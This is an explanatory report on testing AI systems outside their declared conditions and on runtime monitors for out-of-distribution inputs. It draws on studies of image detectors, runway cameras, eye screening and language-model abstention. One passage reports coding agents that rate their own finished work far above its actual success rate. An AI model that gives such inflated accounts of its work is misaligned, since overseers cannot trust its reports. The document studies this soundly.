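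Estimates can still be useful when the assumption is roughly right. Garg and colleagues propose one based on the model's confidence. If the model was right in 90% of the test cases, they find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If only 78% of the new cases exceed it, they predict an accuracy of 78%. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods across a range of image and language datasets. They accept that the method must fail for some shifts.

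Later work improves the estimates but still needs assumptions. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that under distribution shift, confidence may stop tracking accuracy, and models can agree more with each other while being consistently wrong. It therefore combines a specialised model with a broadly trained one. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports estimates of the new error that are 30% to 70% better than leading methods. It looks for shifts that affect only a few features, and calls the problem ill-posed if there is no limit on how the new cases can differ. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research makes strong assumptions about where the change comes from. It tries to handle changes in the population and faults in the data together.

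Labelling some of the new cases avoids the problem, and the number needed can be modest. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study systems that return a shortlist of answers. Suppose an assistant shortlists clinics for each letter, choosing from ten, and each clinic must appear on the shortlist for at least 90% of the letters that belong to it. To guarantee this with 95% confidence, their method needs at least 57 labelled letters per clinic, or 570 in total. If a clinic has fewer, the method has to put it on every shortlist, which meets the requirement but makes its inclusion uninformative. Setting the cut-offs for inclusion twice as precisely takes about four times as many labels, and letters for a rare clinic may take a long time to collect.

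### Testing under several definitions

When there is no agreed definition of "difficult" or "routine", a developer can repeat the test under several definitions. The disagreement matters less if the result barely changes. If the result changes a lot, the developer has to say which definition the claim uses.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) measured question difficulty in several ways. The measures were only weakly related, but language models did worse on harder questions under each of them. Training on easy questions improved performance on hard questions 70% to 100% as much as training on hard ones did. The paper recommends testing with more than one measure of difficulty.

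Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, defined difficulty differently and reached a less encouraging conclusion. They calculated each question's difficulty from the answers of more than 4,000 language models. These ratings had little or no relation to most human measures of difficulty. The number of reasoning steps, for example, correlated with the ratings at 0.49 on one set of maths problems and −0.08 on another. Training on only easy or only hard questions did not consistently improve results at other levels of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues also used different models and divided difficulty into ten levels, so the definition may not be the only reason their conclusion differs.

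Repeating a test this way takes fairly little work, because the system has to process each case only once. Most of the work is in sorting the cases. If two nurses each sort 300 letters under three definitions, and each decision takes a minute, they need 30 hours between them. The developer should choose the definitions beforehand and publish every result, since each extra definition is another chance to find one that makes the system look good.

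### Letting someone else choose the cases

A developer who chooses the test cases can avoid the system's weak spots, even unintentionally. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, requires carmakers to predict how well a car will avoid collisions, then has a laboratory check a few of the predictions. CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing* describes the organisation's plan to set ranges of speeds and configurations and "basically test whatever we think is interesting to test" within them.

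The scoring discourages exaggeration. Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), a prediction for the standard range of a scenario gets up to five verification tests. With five tests, the carmaker keeps this share of the predicted score:

| Tests that match the prediction | Prediction backed by accepted simulations | Prediction without them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |
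| 3 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If a car has a 90% chance of matching its maker's prediction in each test, a prediction without simulations has an 8% chance of scoring nothing. If the car has only a 60% chance of matching in each test, the chance of scoring nothing rises to 66%. A carmaker with weak evidence therefore has a reason to predict less.

Independent choice of test conditions works best for conditions that the tester can set. Euro NCAP's protocol specifies verification tests for changes in the other vehicle's speed or heading, but field data for bad weather and sun glare. It excludes darkness from the ordinary verification tests unless the secretariat requests it.

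This kind of testing also takes a lot of work. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that the 2026 programme significantly increases validation work, and that checking speed limit displays alone takes thousands of kilometres of driving. For the drone detector, Belcaid and colleagues explain that collecting varied real data would require access to many drones and programming them to intrude in different ways. Several images of one intrusion would still be dependent on each other, like repeated runs on the same letter.

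A tester can expose a false claim with cases picked because they look interesting, but needs randomly drawn cases to estimate how often the system fails in ordinary use. A hospital testing an assistant that sorts referral letters could draw 300 letters at random from last year's files and add 50 that its nurses found hard to sort. It should report the two results separately and keep the letters from the developer until the test is over, because a developer who has seen them could tune the assistant to pass.

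## Can a system detect that it has left its declared conditions?

A developer who can't say in words when a photo is too blurred for an AI system can train software on examples of sharp and blurred photos, then limit the claim about the system to photos that the software accepts. This software, a runtime monitor, also serves as the declared limit. An outsider can check a disputed photo by running the same version of the monitor on it. Because the monitor sorts photos in advance, the developer can't reclassify one after a failure. But the limit is only as good as the monitor, and current monitors miss many unfamiliar cases and reject many that the system would have handled correctly.

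### What a monitor can check

A camera system that looks for the runway during a landing could have a monitor to check whether the system has left its declared conditions. The monitor could compare the aircraft's position and tilt, measured by other sensors, with the declared range. It could compare the image with the training images, for example by brightness, and raise an alarm if the image is unusual. It could reject the model's answers when the model's own confidence score is low. Or it could be a separate classifier, trained on examples of good and bad images.

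Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they are meant to detect. Operational design domain (ODD) monitors look for breaches of the declared conditions, out-of-distribution monitors look for inputs unlike the training data, and out-of-model-scope monitors check the model's internal values or output for signs of a mistake. These monitors can give different results for the same image, since a model may find a runway in a snowy image even if it was never trained on snow, and may miss one in an ordinary photo.

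### Why familiar examples are not enough

Developers can't collect examples of every unfamiliar case, so a monitor often has to learn from familiar ones alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that no method can do this reliably without further assumptions. A method is reliable in their sense if its errors approach the lowest achievable level as training examples increase, whatever the unfamiliar cases turn out to be.

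A system can fail to detect that it has left its declared conditions because familiar and unfamiliar cases can look the same. Suppose an assistant was trained only on referral letters about adults, and that the patient's age is missing from 10% of letters about adults and half of letters about children. A monitor that accepts letters without an age wrongly accepts half of the children's letters, while one that rejects them wrongly rejects 10% of the adults' letters. Accepting them causes fewer errors only if less than a sixth of all the letters the assistant receives are about children. The developer can't estimate this share from the training data, however many letters it contains, because none of them are about children.

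Detection can be impossible even if no case could belong to both groups, because a finite set of examples leaves gaps. The chemical model described earlier was trained on alcohols with 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 carbon atoms, and that list doesn't show whether the alcohol with 5 belongs with them. Fang and colleagues proved that a standard type of neural network can't learn to detect all such unfamiliar cases if there are infinitely many possible inputs.

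A monitor can detect unfamiliar cases if every one of them differs from every familiar case by more than a distance the developer knows. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study this situation in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. The monitor can accept anything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It will then never accept an unfamiliar case, and as the examples accumulate, it will accept nearly all the familiar ones. For a condition without a metric, however, nobody knows the distance or how to measure it.

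Fang and colleagues found that detection is possible when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style. An expanded version of their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), advises designing different detectors for different situations instead of expecting one to work everywhere.

### Photos that fool the detectors

The results for vision models fit this theory. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet for mislabelled photos of things that belong to none of its 1,000 categories and found 655, including a fish called a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray. They then set each detector to accept 95% of the familiar photos and counted how many of the unfamiliar ones it accepted.

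One leading classifier, paired with the best of 21 detectors for each test, wrongly accepted 1.2% of the unfamiliar photos in a set of plant photos, 48% in the hardest of the older test sets and 65% of the new photos. No practical combination of model and detector wrongly accepted less than 51% of the new photos. A developer who tested only on the plant photos could therefore describe the monitor as nearly perfect.

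The new photos are an unusually hard test because the people who built the collection had already mistaken them for familiar things. But with the right help, the models could distinguish most of them. One model wrongly accepted only 6% when it was given the names of the unfamiliar things in advance. In practice, a developer doesn't have that list. The best substitute was to ask a language model for 20 categories closely related to each familiar one, which reduced the first model's error from 72% to 51%.

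*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why detectors built on a classifier fail. These detectors check whether an input produces unusual internal values or an uncertain answer, but neither is the same as the input being unfamiliar. The researchers trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its internal values for the two overlapped, and a common detection method did barely better than chance. A classifier can also be uncertain about a familiar photo that shows several objects, because more than one label is right.

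Adding an "anything else" category helps only with unknowns like those in the training data. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in that category but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A separate classifier is therefore better suited to detecting a narrow condition such as blur, for which a developer can collect typical examples, than to detecting "anything unusual".

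### Three monitors for one runway camera

Dario and colleagues tested a runway detector with three simple monitors on 2,212 computer-generated images. The table gives each result as a share of all images.

| Monitor | Model's errors caught | Model's errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Aircraft's position and tilt | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image statistics, such as brightness | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
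| Model's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The three monitors together caught almost half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Among the images they accepted, the error rate was 17.7% (10.5 / 59.2), only slightly better than the 20.2% without monitors. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, compared with the 8.2% that would have been caught by rejecting 41% of images at random.

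This comparison makes the position monitor look a little worse than it is, because some of the images it rejected were outside the declared range, even though the model still found the runway in them. The researchers also chose basic monitors to illustrate the approach, and they conclude that such monitors reject too many inputs to be used in safety-critical systems.

The declared conditions also included clear daylight without fog or rain. The data contained no weather information, so the position monitor could not check this condition and could enforce only the limits already expressed as numbers.

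### Confidence in language models and agents

A language model can decline to answer, so its response can act as a kind of monitor. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions that nobody could answer as written, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight and the question omits it. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined such questions 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it. Newer models have since replaced all of these. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't separate unanswerable questions from those that are merely too hard for the model. A model must recognise the second kind to detect that it has passed a declared limit on difficulty.

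Current models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate, answering 79% of questions correctly. Its net score of 67 implies that it answered about 12% wrongly. So it gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly, while Gemini 4 Carbon did so for only 4%.

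That 4% alone doesn't show that Gemini's refusals are a good monitor, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A customer would also need to know how often the model declines questions it could have answered correctly.

Agents have been poor judges of their own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026) gave three models 100 software tasks, then asked each to review its finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct.

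| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A developer could correct the averages by lowering every estimate, but that wouldn't separate good work from bad. Given one success and one failure, GPT-5.2-Codex rated the success higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the models to look for bugs made their estimates more realistic. It also seemed to help Claude and Gemini tell successes from failures, although the test was too small to be sure.

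Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, likewise found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Stronger models have since overtaken those in both studies, so a developer should repeat the test on the model it sells.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better monitor can raise mostly false alarms if systems rarely leave their limits. Suppose that 0.5% of 20,000 cases are outside the limits, and that a monitor catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm for 2% of the cases inside. It catches 95 of the 100 cases outside and raises 398 false alarms among the 19,900 inside, so only about one in five of its 493 alarms is correct.

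In general, if π is the share of cases outside the limits, *s* the share of these that the monitor catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is:

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

The table shows how this changes in other situations. Its last row uses the best practical result for the 655 ImageNet photos, in which the detector caught 49% of unfamiliar photos and rejected 5% of familiar ones.

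| Situation | Outside cases caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95 of 100 | 398 | 19% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.5% | 95 of 100 | about 100 | 49% |
| 5% of cases outside the limits | 950 of 1,000 | 380 | 71% |
| Detector from the ImageNet test | 49 of 100 | 995 | 5% |

Whether one correct alarm in five is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A clerk who spends two minutes on each case can check 493 alarms in about 16 hours, while checking all 20,000 cases would take 667 hours. But if a car hands control to the driver at every alarm, four out of five takeovers are unnecessary, and the driver may start to ignore the alarms.

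A rise in the number of alarms can reveal a change in conditions even when most alarms are false. If the share of cases outside the limits doubled to 1%, the monitor in the original example would raise about 586 alarms per 20,000 cases instead of 493. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large increase, so the developer would know to investigate. Counting alarms therefore helps detect gradual changes that are hard to notice in any single case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) contrasts gradual changes, such as plants growing around a farm robot, with sudden ones, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse.

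### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease looks for retinal damage in photos of the back of the eye. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed its use and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. The system needs a good enough photo, but there is no agreed metric for "good enough". Its image-quality check made this condition enforceable by passing or failing each photo, but it also rejected many patients' images.

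A strict monitor can improve the system's accuracy while helping fewer patients. Suppose it rejects 20 photos out of 100 and the system reads 95% of the others correctly. The developer can truthfully report 95% accuracy, but only 76 of the 100 patients get a correct result from that photo. The 20 patients whose photos were rejected need a second photo or an examination by a specialist. A developer that uses a monitor as a limit should therefore publish the share of cases the monitor rejects alongside the accuracy.

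A larger trial in Thailand's national screening programme ran from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7% accuracy in detecting sight-threatening disease. Of 7,651 patients, clinics referred 2,412, or 31.5%, because of eye disease, poor eyesight or a photo the system could not grade. That total doesn't show how many referrals were due to the photo alone.

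Specialists in the trial also read every image, so they could catch mistakes on photos that had passed the quality check. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on an eye-screening study, lists more objective decisions about ungradable images as an advantage of AI. Consistency is useful when clinics have different staff, but a consistent check can still be too strict. These studies are too old to show how well current models read eye photos, but any developer that adds a quality check still has to choose how many usable images to reject.

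### Koopman's measures

A developer can learn more about a limit by recording how often the system crosses it. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, proposed several metrics for this in *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020), including how often a vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD). His example is a car designed for the dry weather of Las Vegas, where it occasionally snows. When it snows, the car is outside its ODD, even though it is still in Las Vegas and has made no error.

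Koopman also proposes measuring what share of these exits the vehicle detects. This is harder, because a vehicle can't log an exit it didn't detect. He suggests finding missed exits by investigating the causes of failures and incidents. This will usually overestimate the detection rate, since many missed exits cause no harm. Suppose vehicles leave their ODD 100 times and detect 95 of the exits. If only one of the five missed exits leads to an incident, investigators will know of 96 exits and calculate a detection rate of 99% instead of 95%.

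Checking a random sample of cases without alarms would avoid this bias, but it takes a lot of work. In the base-rate example, only five of the 19,507 cases without an alarm are outside the limits. A reviewer would have to check about 8,800 of the 19,507 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five. For weather, a developer could instead compare the vehicles' alarms with weather records for the same times and places.

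Finally, Koopman wants developers to measure how good the description of the ODD is. A failure that looks like a software fault may be due to a condition that nobody thought to list. His examples include cobblestones, a new style of clothing and groups of 10 or 20 people running in formation near a military base. He thinks an incomplete description may be acceptable if the vehicle can always tell when it has left its ODD. The results for unfamiliar photos suggest that developers can't count on that.

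The same measures would work for the assistant that sorts referral letters. A hospital could count how many letters about children reach the assistant, what share of them it flags, and how many of its mistakes involve something the sorting rule doesn't mention.

### Shared blind spots and human fallbacks

A monitor that depends on the model can fail at the same time as the model. Dario and colleagues added random noise to their runway images. At the highest noise level, the model made mistakes on 82% of the images. The monitor that read the model's internal values caught the mistakes on 5% of the images and missed them on 77%.

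The monitor that used image statistics didn't have this weakness, and it rejected all of the noisiest images. But a monitor that is independent of the model can't detect when the model is performing well, so this one also rejected almost every image with the mildest noise, although the model still handled 68% of them correctly.

Using several models doesn't guarantee independence either. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict success before starting work, all three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. No monitor can detect a condition that doesn't affect the information it receives, such as the air temperature that engineers forgot in the takeoff example.

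These are strong reasons not to rely on a monitor alone, but it can still be useful. A monitor that catches half of the exits gives people a chance to prevent half of the resulting harm, provided that trusting it doesn't make them less careful. The person who takes over should have information that the monitor lacks, and enough time to use it. An eye specialist can examine the patient again the following week, but a driver may have only a second, as in the crashes where, according to NHTSA, Tesla's degradation detection warned the driver too late or not at all.

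Incident reports, which European regulators already require for automated vehicles, can reveal conditions that the monitor and the human fallback both missed. They arrive only after something has gone wrong, so they suit a text classifier better than a car. They also help only if the developer both retrains the monitor and adds the missing condition to the written limit. If the developer only retrains the monitor, users won't learn about the condition, and a later update could stop the monitor from detecting it without anyone outside the company noticing.
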